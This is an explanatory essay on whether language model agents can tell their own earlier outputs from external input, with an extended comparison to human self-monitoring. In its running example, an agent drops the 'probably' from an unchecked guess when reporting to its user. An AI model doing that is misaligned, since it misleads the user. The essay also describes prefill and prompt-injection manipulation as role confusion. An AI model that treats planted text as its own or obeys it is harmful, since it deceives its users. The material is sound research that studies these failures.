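# Whether language model agents can tell their own earlier outputs from external input

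## What does an agent see, and what would count as knowing which parts are its own?

A language model agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that lets it act. The model can run commands, edit files, search the web and read the results, and it continues until it finishes the task or runs out of room. Apart from what it learned in training, it has only one long text to work from, called the context. The context contains the user's request, files, web pages, what the model itself has written since the task began, and sometimes text that an attacker has planted. Source attribution means deciding where a given stretch of the context came from. An agent needs some version of this skill because it should treat a request from its user, a sentence on a stranger's website and its own earlier guess quite differently.

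Suppose a user's nightly export job, which sends one large request to a server, keeps hitting its time limit, and the user asks a coding agent to set a better one. The agent notes in its reasoning that the job's network library probably tries a request three times before giving up, though it has not checked. It then tells the user that the library tries three times, leaving out the "probably". Next it opens a web page about the library, which lists a timeout of 30 seconds per attempt. Twenty steps later, it multiplies the two numbers and writes a limit of 90 seconds into a configuration file. By then both numbers appear in plain sentences in the same text, although the 30 came from a page that anyone can inspect and the three came from the model alone.

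### One token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampler, a small program outside the model, draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the end of the sequence. The model then runs again on the longer sequence, so generating a sentence of twenty tokens takes twenty runs.

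Each token is sampled outside the model. When the agent wrote "three", the model produced a distribution that gave "three" some probability, the sampler picked it, and "three" was fed back as input in the same way as a word the user had typed. Nothing in this procedure marks the token to show who produced it, and the model's computation at that position is the same in either case. To determine later where "three" came from, the model has to infer it from the tokens themselves and how they fit together.

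Researchers call text on-policy when the model reading it also wrote it, and off-policy when it came from anyone or anything else, including a different model.

### Who builds the context

The harness is the software around the model that assembles the context, runs the tools and stores the history. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* lists, among the things that take up room, the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), descriptions of the available tools, every message, every tool result and the model's own reasoning. A harness may add more. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of notes that the model wrote to itself in earlier sessions, according to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*. These notes are the model's own words, but they arrive from a file on disk.

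OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, describes tool use as a loop. The model writes a message addressed to a tool. The application runs the tool, appends the result as a new message, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn. In the export case, opening the web page took one pass through this loop.

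The model still receives "a single continuous stream of tokens" (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). Role tags are special markers that divide this stream, labelling each stretch as system, user, assistant, reasoning or tool text. In OpenAI's harmony format, each message opens with a marker, followed by the name of the role, and further markers set off the content. The context ends with an assistant message that the harness has opened and left empty, and the model continues from there.

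Ye and colleagues also explain what the model is meant to infer from each tag. User text comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a response. Assistant text is the model's own output, which it should trust and continue. Reasoning is the model's own thinking, whose conclusions it should act on. Tool text is outside material that the model should use but never obey.

All of this assumes that the harness labels text accurately. OpenAI defines the assistant role as text sampled from the model, but the same document explains that the application always sets the role and that developers may send assistant messages the assistant did not generate. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise explains that assistant messages need not come from Claude. So an assistant turn is context labelled as the model's output, whoever wrote it. OpenAI gives tool results their own role, whereas Anthropic's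 interface puts them inside user messages, as Anthropic's *Thinking* explains. Anthropic also merges consecutive messages with the same role into a single turn, so if a developer adds an assistant message they wrote right after one the model generated, the boundary between them disappears.

A prefill is text that someone else writes and places in an assistant turn as if the model had produced it. Developers have used prefills for harmless purposes such as fixing the format of an answer. If the assistant turn ends with "The answer is (", for example, the next token will be a letter. Safety researchers use them to start a model partway through some bad behaviour and see whether it continues. Anthropic uses the word only for text at the very end of the context, and its models since the Claude 4.5 generation reject requests that contain a prefill in this sense. Earlier assistant turns can still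 contain text from any author. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, use the word more broadly, to include planted reasoning, a planted start to an answer and a whole invented past turn. They call a model's ability to distinguish such text from its own "prefill awareness".

Off-policy text can also get into assistant turns without anyone meaning to deceive. A router may switch a conversation to another model halfway through, or a second model may take over after the first one refuses. The new model's context then contains assistant turns that a different model wrote. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives developers instructions for both cases, and for a turn by another company's model.

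### What survives from one step to the next

Two things carry over while an agent works, the text and a store of internal activations computed from it. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. When the model processes later tokens, it uses some of these activations, called keys and values, to draw on earlier parts of the context. Servers cache the keys and values to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

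The cache holds no separate record of which tokens the model wrote, because it is computed from the tokens alone. It does hold information that the text doesn't state. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports evidence that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, settles on a topic before it writes the first word of an answer, and that the cached entries for the user's prompt hold that intention. But if the same model reads the same tokens in the same order, it computes the same keys and values, give or take rounding, so a server can delete the cache and rebuild it from the text, losing only time.

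The model therefore depends on the text, which the harness usually stores. Anthropic's interface is stateless by default, so the harness sends the whole history again with every request. If the history comes back complete and unchanged, the model has the same context as before, but the history is often incomplete or altered.

An agent's reasoning is the part of its earlier output most likely to be removed from its context. On older Claude models, Anthropic strips the reasoning from earlier turns once the user sends a new message; recent models keep it. In the export case, stripping would remove the agent's note that it had not checked, but leave the unqualified claim that the library tries three times. Anyone reading that context later, including the model, could not tell that the claim began as a guess.

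Reasoning is also the only part of the history that Anthropic returns in encrypted form. On Claude Fable 5.2 and several other recent models, the server checks that everything before a piece of reasoning is unchanged. If something has changed, the server rejects the request or drops the reasoning. The purpose is to stop outsiders from extracting Claude's reasoning to train rival models, according to Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking*. The server's software does the checking, so the model gains no new ability to recognise its own words. Ordinary assistant text has no such check of its own.

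Long tasks can change the context more drastically through compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a process in which the model writes a summary that replaces the older turns, while the harness can keep the most recent ones word for word. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that people cannot read. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, has an option that keeps the system and input messages and replaces the rest of the conversation with a summary. Suppose the export agent's summary reads "Library tries three times, 30 seconds per attempt." The model wrote all of this, though it took one of the facts from the web page. Knowing that the model wrote the summary therefore doesn't establish where the information came from, and the context doesn't show this unless the summary records its sources.

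Wang and colleagues found that just reloading saved conversations in Inspect sometimes inserted hidden tags into assistant messages written by GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited those tags as a sign of where the messages came from, and its attributions changed once the researchers removed them. A test of whether a model knows its own words can easily end up testing whether it notices text added by the harness.

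### Surprise and entropy

If neither a tag nor a memory establishes who wrote a passage, it may still help to measure how closely the passage matches the model's own predictions. Two quantities measure this.

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that, just before the agent wrote "three", the model gave "three" a probability of 0.5 and "two" and "five" 0.25 each. Then "three" carries −ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats of surprise, and "five" carries 1.39. Entropy is the average surprise that the model should expect from the next token:

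H = −Σ p ln p = (0.5 × 0.69) + (0.25 × 1.39) + (0.25 × 1.39) ≈ 1.04 nats.

A model that is nearly certain what comes next has an entropy close to zero.

When the next token is drawn from the model's own distribution, its expected surprise equals the entropy of that distribution. G. and Lindsey build on this fact, which follows from the definition of entropy. The equality need not hold for text from another source. If someone else always writes "five" at this point, the surprise is 1.39 nats each time, about 0.35 above the entropy. Over a long passage such excesses add up, and a model with access to them would have some evidence that it had not written the text.

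High surprise is better evidence that text came from outside than low surprise is that the model wrote it. An outsider who always writes "three" produces a surprise of only 0.69 nats, less than the model's own sampling would on average. Famous quotations and boilerplate code are similarly predictable, so low surprise is little evidence of authorship. Many samplers also complicate the comparison by favouring the likeliest tokens, which makes the model's real output less surprising than its entropy predicts.

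How surprising a token is also depends on everything that came before it. With the claim about three tries and the page about 30 seconds both in context, "90" was almost certain. Without those earlier turns, "90" is one of many possible numbers, so the model's own token looks like external input. G. and Lindsey created this kind of mismatch on purpose. They took opening words that the model had produced when asked to describe haggis and placed them under a prompt that asked it to think of a food. They counted the result as off-policy, although the model had written the words. Wang and colleagues similarly define a model's own text as what the current model produced in the current interaction.

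### Four meanings of "telling"

The question of whether the export agent can tell that "the library tries three times" was its own contribution could mean at least four things, and experiments on the subject do not all test the same one.

Knowing which parts are its own could mean that an agent reads the labels. The sentence is in an assistant turn and the timeout is under a tool tag, so an agent that reads tags correctly identifies the source of both. But it also mistakes every prefill, which is text someone else wrote and placed in an assistant turn, for its own output. Its attributions can be no more accurate than the harness's labels.

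Knowing which parts are its own could mean that the agent recognises its own style. Self-recognition in this sense is identifying a text as one's own from the text alone, without a label. This would work on the notes file and might expose a clumsy prefill. It would fail on a good imitation and on text too short to have a style, such as "90".

Knowing could also mean reporting correctly when someone asks, "Did you write this?" A model can get the answer right from the tag, from the style or from a lucky guess about what it would probably have written.

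Finally, it could mean giving each source the right weight when acting. The agent should use the 30 seconds from the web page as information but ignore any orders hidden there, and it should check its own "three" before building on it. Under OpenAI's rules, assistant and tool messages have no authority to give instructions, but the rules leave open how far the agent should believe them. According to Ye and colleagues, the assistant tag makes a model more likely to trust the text, so an agent may believe a message too readily even when that message has no authority.

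A model can have one of these abilities without another. Label and style conflict whenever a prefill imitates the model well or the model's notes come back under someone else's tag. Ye and colleagues call it role confusion when a model internally assigns text to a role other than the one on the text's tag.

Wang and colleagues measured how often a model's report and its actions diverge. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 low-stakes choices, such as indie games or blockbusters, and planted text that argued against its usual preference. They recorded whether the model drifted back to that preference and whether, when asked afterwards, it said that some of its text had been inserted. In 32 to 40 per cent of trials, depending on where they planted the text, the model did only one of these. When they planted the start of an answer, it identified the insertion but went along with it in 28 per cent of trials.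 When they planted a whole past turn, it returned to its own preference without identifying the insertion, also in 28 per cent. The second result is hard to interpret, because a model that strongly prefers indie games may return to them without noticing that someone else wrote the earlier turn.

G. and Lindsey looked for a similar split inside a model. Llama's entropy was lower on its own text than on other models' text, which is an implicit form of recognition, and an internal signal for surprise accounted for part of the effect. They then asked the model whether someone had prefilled its answer, and could flip its verdict by overwriting the cached entries for the user's prompt. The flip came entirely from the part of that change that did not lie along the surprise and entropy signals. So, in this model at least, the answer to a direct question about prefilling depends on a different mechanism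 from the drop in entropy. Their prompts were short and simple, and they say they did not test agents, whose contexts alternate between the model's own words and large amounts of tool output.

An agent can behave well without knowing who wrote what. One that checks every number before using it would look up the number of tries and find its mistake, if it had made one, without knowing who first wrote "three". Another agent might answer every question about authorship correctly and still write 90 into the file.

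## Why can a model mistake its own output for evidence about the world?

The export agent wrote 90 seconds into the file because it relied on a number it had guessed earlier. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to expect this mistake from a model that learned by predicting other people's text. Someone who writes "the library tries three times" has usually read the documentation, so the sentence is good evidence about the library, and a model that learns to predict such text learns to use it as evidence. When the model later generates the same sentence without having read anything, the sentence is only a guess, but the model still treats it as if it came from someone who had read the documentation.

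Researchers call this mistake an auto-suggestive delusion. It requires a fact that the people who produced the training text knew but the model cannot see. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper. The model guesses "Maxwell" at random, then writes as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

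### Two boxes and two posteriors

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. A demonstrator who knows where the prize is picks the right box 90 per cent of the time. A model learns to predict his picks and their results from many recorded rounds, but the records never state where the prize was before he picked. When the model acts in his place, it can only pick at random. If it picks A, how confident should it then be that the prize is in A?

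Conditioning means keeping only the cases in which the observed event happened. Among the recorded rounds in which the demonstrator picked A, the prize was there 90 per cent of the time, so conditioning gives 0.9. That is correct for someone watching the demonstrator. But the model's own pick was drawn at random and is unrelated to where the prize is, so the model's confidence should stay at 0.5. An action like this is a causal intervention, which sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from whatever normally determines it. The notation do(a) marks an action a as an intervention.

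Ortega and colleagues compare the two posteriors, meaning the probabilities that the model should assign once it has taken everything into account:

p(θ | a, o) = p(θ) p(a | θ) p(o | θ, a) / Σ p(θ′) p(a | θ′) p(o | θ′, a)

p(θ | do(a), o) = p(θ) p(o | θ, a) / Σ p(θ′) p(o | θ′, a)

Here θ is the hidden fact (which box holds the prize), a is the pick, and o is what the model observes afterwards. The prior p(θ) is the probability of each location before anyone picks, p(a | θ) is the probability that the demonstrator picks a when the prize is at θ, and p(o | θ, a) is the probability of observing o given both θ and a. The sums run over every possible location θ′ and make the probabilities add up to one.

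The second formula is the same as the first but leaves out p(a | θ). Before any observation, the first gives 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9, and the second gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. In Ortega and colleagues' version, the demonstrator never errs, so a model that conditions on its own choice assigns probability 1 to winning, whichever box it chose.

Strong feedback ends the delusion at once. If the model opens box A and finds it empty, both formulas give A a probability of zero. Weak feedback may not be enough. If the model instead gets a hint, right 80 per cent of the time, that the prize is in B, its probability for A should fall to 0.2, but a model that treats its own pick as evidence arrives at 0.69. If it picks A again and a second, independent hint points to B, the correct probability falls to 0.06, while the model's rises to 0.84. Each repeated pick multiplies the model's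 odds on A by nine and each hint only divides them by four, so its confidence in A could keep growing indefinitely even if every hint points to B.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found this pattern in a simulation with five options, one of them correct. Each choice was followed by noisy feedback. In some settings, a learner that treated its past choices as if the demonstrator had made them picked an option at random and repeated it for 2,000 steps, so it was right in only about one run in five. A slight change in the reliability of the demonstrator or the feedback could turn success into failure, as one would expect if the outcome depends on which of two multipliers is larger. A learner that treated its choices as interventions matched the demonstrator wherever the feedback carried any information.

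### Trained on others' text, run on its own

A model can mistake its own output for evidence about the world because it is used differently from how it was trained. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it predicts text that already exists, and its predictions don't affect the text that follows. In use, its output becomes part of its input without being marked as its own, and the model processes it using what it learned about other authors.

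In the two-box case, the context looks ordinary and the model predicts the demonstrator as well as anyone could, but it wrongly applies that correct prediction to itself. Douglas and colleagues therefore argue that a larger model, or more of the same data, will not remove the delusion. A more familiar problem with running a model on its own output is that an early mistake can lead it into situations its training data never covered, where it predicts badly. Broader data and a better model help with that problem.

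### Factual and counterfactual training signals

As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while a demonstrator watches. In each round, only the demonstrator is told where the prize is. The model assigns a probability to each pick the demonstrator might make, then samples its own pick from those probabilities. The demonstrator then reveals what he would have picked, and the model's loss is higher the less probability it gave that pick. The round continues from the model's pick, not the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's pick is therefore a counterfactual signal, because it concerns an action that nobody took. The signal for observations is factual, because the loss depends on how well the model predicted what it actually observed next.

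After the model has picked A at random, the prize is in A only half the time, so the demonstrator's answers at the next step split evenly between the boxes, and the model learns to predict that split. If it had learned from recordings of the demonstrator instead, it would expect A again with probability 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), because a demonstrator who has picked A probably has a reason.

Ortega and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible model that minimises both losses will treat all its past actions as interventions and all its observations as evidence. They also simulated a game with five slot-machine arms, using known probabilities rather than a trained network. The demonstrator chose the best arm 60 per cent of the time. In three 20-round runs, the agent treated its past actions as evidence. It settled mostly on a wrong arm in two of them, and in one of those two it won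 only five times. In three other runs, it treated its past actions as interventions, and by the end of each it was mostly choosing the best arm. These runs illustrate the argument, but three of each kind are too few to measure how often the difference matters.

The method is hard to use because it needs a demonstrator who knows the hidden fact and can respond at every step. Recordings can't replace the demonstrator. If the model picks A where the recorded demonstrator picked B, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next, and another recording that begins with A may come from a round with the prize elsewhere. Ortega and colleagues left that problem open. They add that in conversation, since either party might produce a given word, a model would have to learn every token twice, once as its own action and once as someone else's. An assistant tag could in principle mark the difference,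 if the tag were accurate and training encouraged the model to use it.

### Training on the results of its own actions

Douglas and colleagues proved that a less demanding method also works, at least in simple settings. The model acts, software records the actual outcome, and the model trains on those records. In the demonstrator's records, picking A finds the prize 90 per cent of the time. In records of the model's own random picks, it finds the prize 50 per cent of the time. An ordinary predictor trained on the second set gets the right answer with no demonstrator present.

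Douglas and colleagues tested this on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five changed. The demonstrators knew the whole code and always succeeded. A small transformer trained on their games learned the ten fixed settings and, once it had flipped the remaining switches, overconfidently predicted that the lock would open. The gap between its predictions and the true chances scored 1.3863. (Certainty about an event whose real chance is one in four would score the same, since ln 4 = 1.3863.) Training the model on its own games, with the failures labelled, cut the score to 0.1773. The share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, so the model had mostly become better at predicting when it would fail.

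Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text goes back into its training data without being checked against real outcomes, the model will only confirm its own delusions.

Current assistants get a good deal of training on their own output, so the argument applies to them less directly. Douglas and colleagues count reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later behaviour, among the methods that should reduce the problem. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), an agent tries actions and learns to predict the states that follow, which is close to the factual signal. G. and Lindsey found that post-training also changes how some models process their own text internally. But an outcome can correct a guess only if it depends on the guess. If the nightly export happens to finish within 90 seconds, a reward for a working job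 teaches the agent nothing about whether the library tries three times.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for and against the argument. The researchers gave Google's Gemma 2 models a game with ten buttons and a history in which one button appeared up to 100 times, regardless of its reward. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time. For histories with at most ten repetitions, reinforcement learning on the model's own results cut the rate from 70 to 35 per cent, but the rate stayed high when there were many repetitions. These results fit the argument, since a demonstrator who knew the best button would have left a history like this. But the 27-billion-parameter model chose the frequent button only 14 per cent of the time without this extra training, and the argument doesn't explain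 why size should help. The smaller model may simply have been copying. The researchers also built the histories from random choices, not the models' own, so the test measures how models interpret past actions in general.

*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models on similar games, some by reinforcement learning and some on expert play. Both kinds did better overall than untrained models, but they were more likely to stop exploring too early and fail badly.

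Some recent training methods recreate the original mismatch. In self-distillation, a copy of a model that has the worked solution in its context teaches a copy that does not. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that a model with the solution used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 9 times per answer, compared with about 183 times without it. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 correct answers. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 54.79 to 20.21 when those answers had been written with the solution in context, but only to 51.04 when they had been written without it.

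The informed answers were also much shorter, which may explain part of the drop in performance, although directly penalising the hedging words lowered performance too. Scoring the student's own attempts with the informed teacher, which resembles counterfactual teaching, still cut the AIME score by about 40 per cent. A teacher that already has the solution never has to search for it, so a student that copies that teacher gets no practice in searching, which alone could explain the drop. The result therefore doesn't show that the student treated its own output as evidence. It also doesn't refute Ortega and colleagues' proof, because the training used a different loss.

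### When an earlier output does carry information

Treating every past output as a bare intervention would also be a mistake. Suppose the model receives a hint that is right 80 per cent of the time, always follows it, and writes "A". If the hint is still in the context, the model should be 80 per cent confident in A. Its own "A" adds no evidence, and counting both would use the hint twice and raise the figure to 94 per cent. If the harness has since deleted the hint, "A" is the only trace of it. The model should still be 80 per cent confident, but the formula with do(a) gives 50 per cent and the one built on the demonstrator gives 90 per cent.

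The formula with do(a) is exact only if any connection between the model's actions and the hidden fact runs through things the model can still see. Swamy and colleagues state this condition for their own version. When it fails, the model should put p(a | θ) back into the formula, based on how often the model itself has been right, not the demonstrator. If the earlier claim was a blind guess, that term is the same for both boxes and cancels, which gives 0.5 again. If the claim came from a tool check whose result compaction has removed, the term may be close to one. An agent therefore needs to know how it arrived at an earlier claim.

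Written reasoning can be useful even without new information from outside. Both posteriors apply to a reasoner that has already drawn every consequence of what it can see, but a language model does a limited amount of computation per token. If it has worked out over several lines that 17 × 24 = 408, it can reuse the written result instead of calculating it again, and the result deserves as much trust as the model's arithmetic usually does. Kim and colleagues similarly describe mathematical reasoning as a process in which earlier tokens let the model update its beliefs about competing hypotheses.

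An agent's forecast of what an action will do deserves more caution. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in a simulated household, much of the benefit of such forecasts came from restating what the agent already knew. An agent that trusts an optimistic forecast may act when the conditions for the action don't hold, so the recommended safeguard is to check the environment before acting.

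### Predictions that could fail

If the argument is right, a model's confidence after a random guess will depend on how reliable the people in its training data were. If researchers trained small models on demonstrators who were right 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the time, the models' confidence after a random pick in the two-box game should be 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 respectively. Large language models should be more confident in a number they guessed when the text is in the style of technical documentation than when it is in the style of forum speculation. A general tendency to stay consistent with earlier text would produce no such difference, so finding none would count against the argument.

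Another test would compare the effects of a model's own guesses with those of randomly inserted words. A model with only pretraining should become equally confident after either. Training on outcomes should weaken the effect of its own guesses but leave its trust in informed outsiders intact. If its trust in its own guesses and in informed outsiders fell equally, the model would have become more sceptical in general without learning to treat its own outputs as interventions.

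A third test is whether the agent corrects itself after clear feedback. Models make more errors after earlier ones, but several mechanisms could cause this. If the export agent read in the library's documentation that the library tries five times, and still calculated with three, an auto-suggestive delusion would be a poor explanation, because even a deluded agent should correct itself when it sees evidence that strong.

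## How do people tell their own acts and thoughts from what comes from outside?

An agent that treats its own guess as evidence has lost track of where the claim came from. People do this too, and psychologists have two main accounts of how they usually avoid it. In the first, when a person acts, the brain predicts what the movement will feel, look or sound like and discounts whatever matches the prediction. In the second, when a person remembers something, they infer from what the memory is like whether it came from the world or from their own mind. The first mechanism needs a prediction made before the event, while the second can start from the memory alone, so one could fail while the other still worked.

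### A prediction sent along with the movement

When a person looks from left to right, the image sweeps across each retina but the room seems to stay still. If they push gently on the side of one eyeball with a finger, the room appears to jump. The image shifts in both cases, but the brain sends a command to the eye muscles only in the first.

In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt studied the same puzzle in flies. A fly inside a striped drum turns to follow the stripes when the drum rotates. When the drum is still, the fly can turn freely, although its own turning also sweeps the stripes across its eyes. To test whether the brain switches off the following response during voluntary movement, they twisted the fly's head 180 degrees and fixed it there, which reversed the direction in which the stripes crossed its eyes. The reversal should have made no difference if the response were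 off, but once the fly began to turn, it kept circling. They concluded that the brain uses a copy of the motor command to subtract the visual motion it expects. In the twisted fly, the actual motion was opposite to the expected motion, so the subtraction increased the motion signal instead of cancelling it. Roger Sperry reached a similar conclusion the same year, after seeing fish circle when he had surgically rotated an eye. He introduced the term corollary discharge, now a common name for the copied command.

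The comparator model generalises this idea. A forward model, a learned simulation of the body, uses the copied command to predict the sensations that the movement will cause. The brain compares this prediction with the actual sensations, dampens those that match and attributes the rest to the outside world. If this is right, the dampening should depend on how closely the sensations match the prediction, and movement alone should not produce it.

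Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999), in *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, had people tickle themselves through a pair of robots. Participants moved one robot with the left hand, and the other copied the movement, stroking the right palm with a piece of foam. They rated these strokes as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than the same strokes produced by a robot alone. The researchers then delayed the strokes by up to 300 milliseconds, or rotated their direction by 30, 60 or 90 degrees. The strokes felt more tickly as the delay grew from zero to 200 milliseconds, and as the rotation increased. The left hand made the same movement throughout and the right palm received the same stimulus, so only the difference in timing or direction between them could explain the change.

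In *The Cerebellum Contributes to Somatosensory Cortical Activity during Self-Produced Tactile Stimulation* (1999), the same three researchers report scanning the brains of six volunteers. The brain areas that process touch were less active when the volunteers stroked their own palm than when an experimenter stroked it. Activity in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, was correlated with activity in those areas during self-touch but not during touch by the experimenter. This would be expected if the cerebellum supplied the prediction, but a correlation in six people can't establish that it does.

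Ratings of ticklishness are subjective, but asking people to match a force gives a more objective measure. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues tested six pairs of people. Each person rested their left index finger under a lever, and the two took turns pressing on the other's finger for three seconds. The researchers told both people to apply the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force started at 0.25 newtons and rose by an average of 38 per cent per turn, and by 3.2 newtons over eight turns.

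In a second experiment, 12 people worked alone. A motor pressed on the left index finger, and they reproduced the force either by pressing on that finger with the right hand or by moving a joystick that controlled the motor. They pressed too hard when pushing directly but were much more accurate with the joystick, where the relation between movement and force was unfamiliar. Shergill and colleagues estimate that a force feels about half as strong when people produce it themselves. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, since the whole task was to judge the force.

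Researchers still dispute how exact the prediction has to be. *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* reports that touching oneself also makes another person's tickling less ticklish, which suggests a more general inhibition. But general inhibition explains less well why the rotated strokes tickled more even though they arrived on time. *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* explains force matching differently, proposing that the brain lowers its confidence in sensations it has caused, which makes the force seem weaker. *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* reports that touch is normally dampened less when it arrives 100 milliseconds late, but that people can learn to expect the delay.

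### Working out where a memory came from

Corollary discharge does little to help someone remember in the evening whether they took a pill that morning or only thought about taking it. In the early 1980s, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the concept of reality monitoring, the ability to judge whether a remembered item was perceived or imagined. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a broader framework that also covers telling outside sources apart, such as whether a fact came from a newspaper or a friend.

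According to the framework, memories carry no label stating their source. Johnson and Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, that people infer the source from cues. Memories of real events tend to have more perceptual detail and more information about place and time, while memories of imagined events tend to retain more traces of the mental effort that produced them. No cue is decisive because the two kinds of memory overlap. For example, some dreams are more vivid than some waking events.

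Most of these judgements are quick, but people can reason more slowly when a mistake would matter. For instance, someone who seems to remember Frank at a party may recall that he was out of town that night. The same process produces both right and wrong answers, and errors are more common when sources are similar, attention is divided or time is short. Johnson, Kounios and Reeder found in *Time-Course Studies of Reality Monitoring and Recognition* that people can recognise an item before they can tell where it came from.

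A common laboratory test uses familiar word pairs. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, gave 45 people 288 pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". In some trials participants saw or heard the whole pair. In others they received only "Laurel and" and had to supply "Hardy" themselves. They then said the pair aloud or silently. After each block of 24 pairs, they received first words from those pairs, mixed with 12 new ones, and had to say whether they had perceived the second word, imagined it, or not encountered the pair in the experiment.

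Participants recognised pairs better when they had supplied the second word themselves. Their score, the share of old pairs they recognised minus the share of new pairs they wrongly called old, was 89.8 per cent for these pairs and 82.8 per cent for the others. But they were more likely to mistake an imagined word for a perceived one than the reverse. They judged the source better when they spoke the pairs aloud, and worse when they heard the pairs than when they saw them. Garrison and colleagues had expected worse judgements for heard pairs, because a word spoken in one's head is more like a word heard than a word read.

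One explanation for the outward bias is that people expect to remember their own mental work. If they remember an item but no effort in producing it, they conclude that it came from someone else, which researchers call the "it had to be you" effect. Another is that people may take a little perceptual detail as proof that something was real. For instance, imagining words in another speaker's voice makes people more likely to claim later that the speaker said them. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people more often claimed to have seen an imagined object if it resembled things they really had seen, and that they made more of these errors when they had seen more such things.

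Inference causes a similar error. People who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remember hearing that he broke it. The export agent did something close to this when it supplied a plausible detail and later used that detail as if it had read it.

Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, had students take part in small groups and later judge who had produced which items. The students could tell their own contributions from another person's more easily than they could tell two other people's apart. That makes sense if memories of one's own contributions contain traces that memories of other people's contributions lack.

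### Imagining and seeing at the same time

People need to tell their own thoughts from outside input even before memory is involved, because imagination uses much of the same brain machinery as perception. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, argue that this reuse makes sense. Someone who imagines turning a couch to see whether it will fit through a door needs everything they have learned about how objects move, and a separate system for imagination would have to duplicate all of it. But because the system is shared, activity in it may come from either imagination or perception. Similarly, a language model uses one network to process both its own text and everyone else's.

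If imagery worked like self-touch, the brain would discount a sight that matched what a person intended to imagine. In a 1910 experiment, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. They all mistook the pictures for their own imagery.

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested the same idea online with more than 270 people. Participants imagined slanted stripes while watching visual noise. On the last trial, real but barely visible stripes slowly appeared in the noise. Each participant had only one such trial, because people who know that a real pattern may appear start to look for it. When the real stripes matched the imagined ones, 41 per cent of people judged them real, compared with 25 per cent when the real stripes were at right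 angles to them. Matching imagery made people more likely to accept a pattern as real, which is the opposite of what discounting predicts.

The researchers explain this by supposing that the two signals add together and that people judge the total real if it crosses a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, the faint stripes contribute 0.7 and the imagery 0.5. Neither would seem real alone, but their total of 1.2 crosses the threshold. As this account predicts, people who judged stripes real when they matched their imagery also rated that imagery as more vivid. In a second experiment with 339 people, there were no real stripes, and those who wrongly reported some again rated their imagery as more vivid. The evidence comes from simple, barely visible patterns, but it suggests that the cancellation seen in touch doesn't extend to everything the brain generates.

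Brain imaging has since identified areas that may be involved. In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues, 2025), activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area near the temples, reflected the combined strength of imagery and perception and predicted when people would confuse the two. The researchers think the anterior insula, a region deeper in the brain, then applies the threshold, according to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*. They had not yet tested whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus changes what people take to be real, so the evidence for these areas' role is correlational.

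Strength can't be the only cue. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea point out that imagery can be richly detailed, so detail alone does not distinguish it from perception. Deliberate control alone does not distinguish them either, because some images come to mind involuntarily and people also exercise control when they pay attention to real things. Dijkstra and colleagues suggest that the brain weighs several such cues together, much as the source monitoring framework proposes for memory.

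### Schizophrenia and the limits of the comparator

Many people with schizophrenia hear voices, and some feel that an outside force controls their movements. The comparator model offers an explanation for both. If the corollary discharge is missing or the comparison fails, the results of a person's own act have no matching prediction and seem to come from someone else. *Functional Connectivity between the Cerebellum and Somatosensory Areas* notes that in force-matching tasks, patients with schizophrenia dampen the sensation of their own touch less than other people do. On memory tests, they often have trouble telling imagined items from perceived ones even when they recognise the items normally, so generally poor memory doesn't explain the difficulty.

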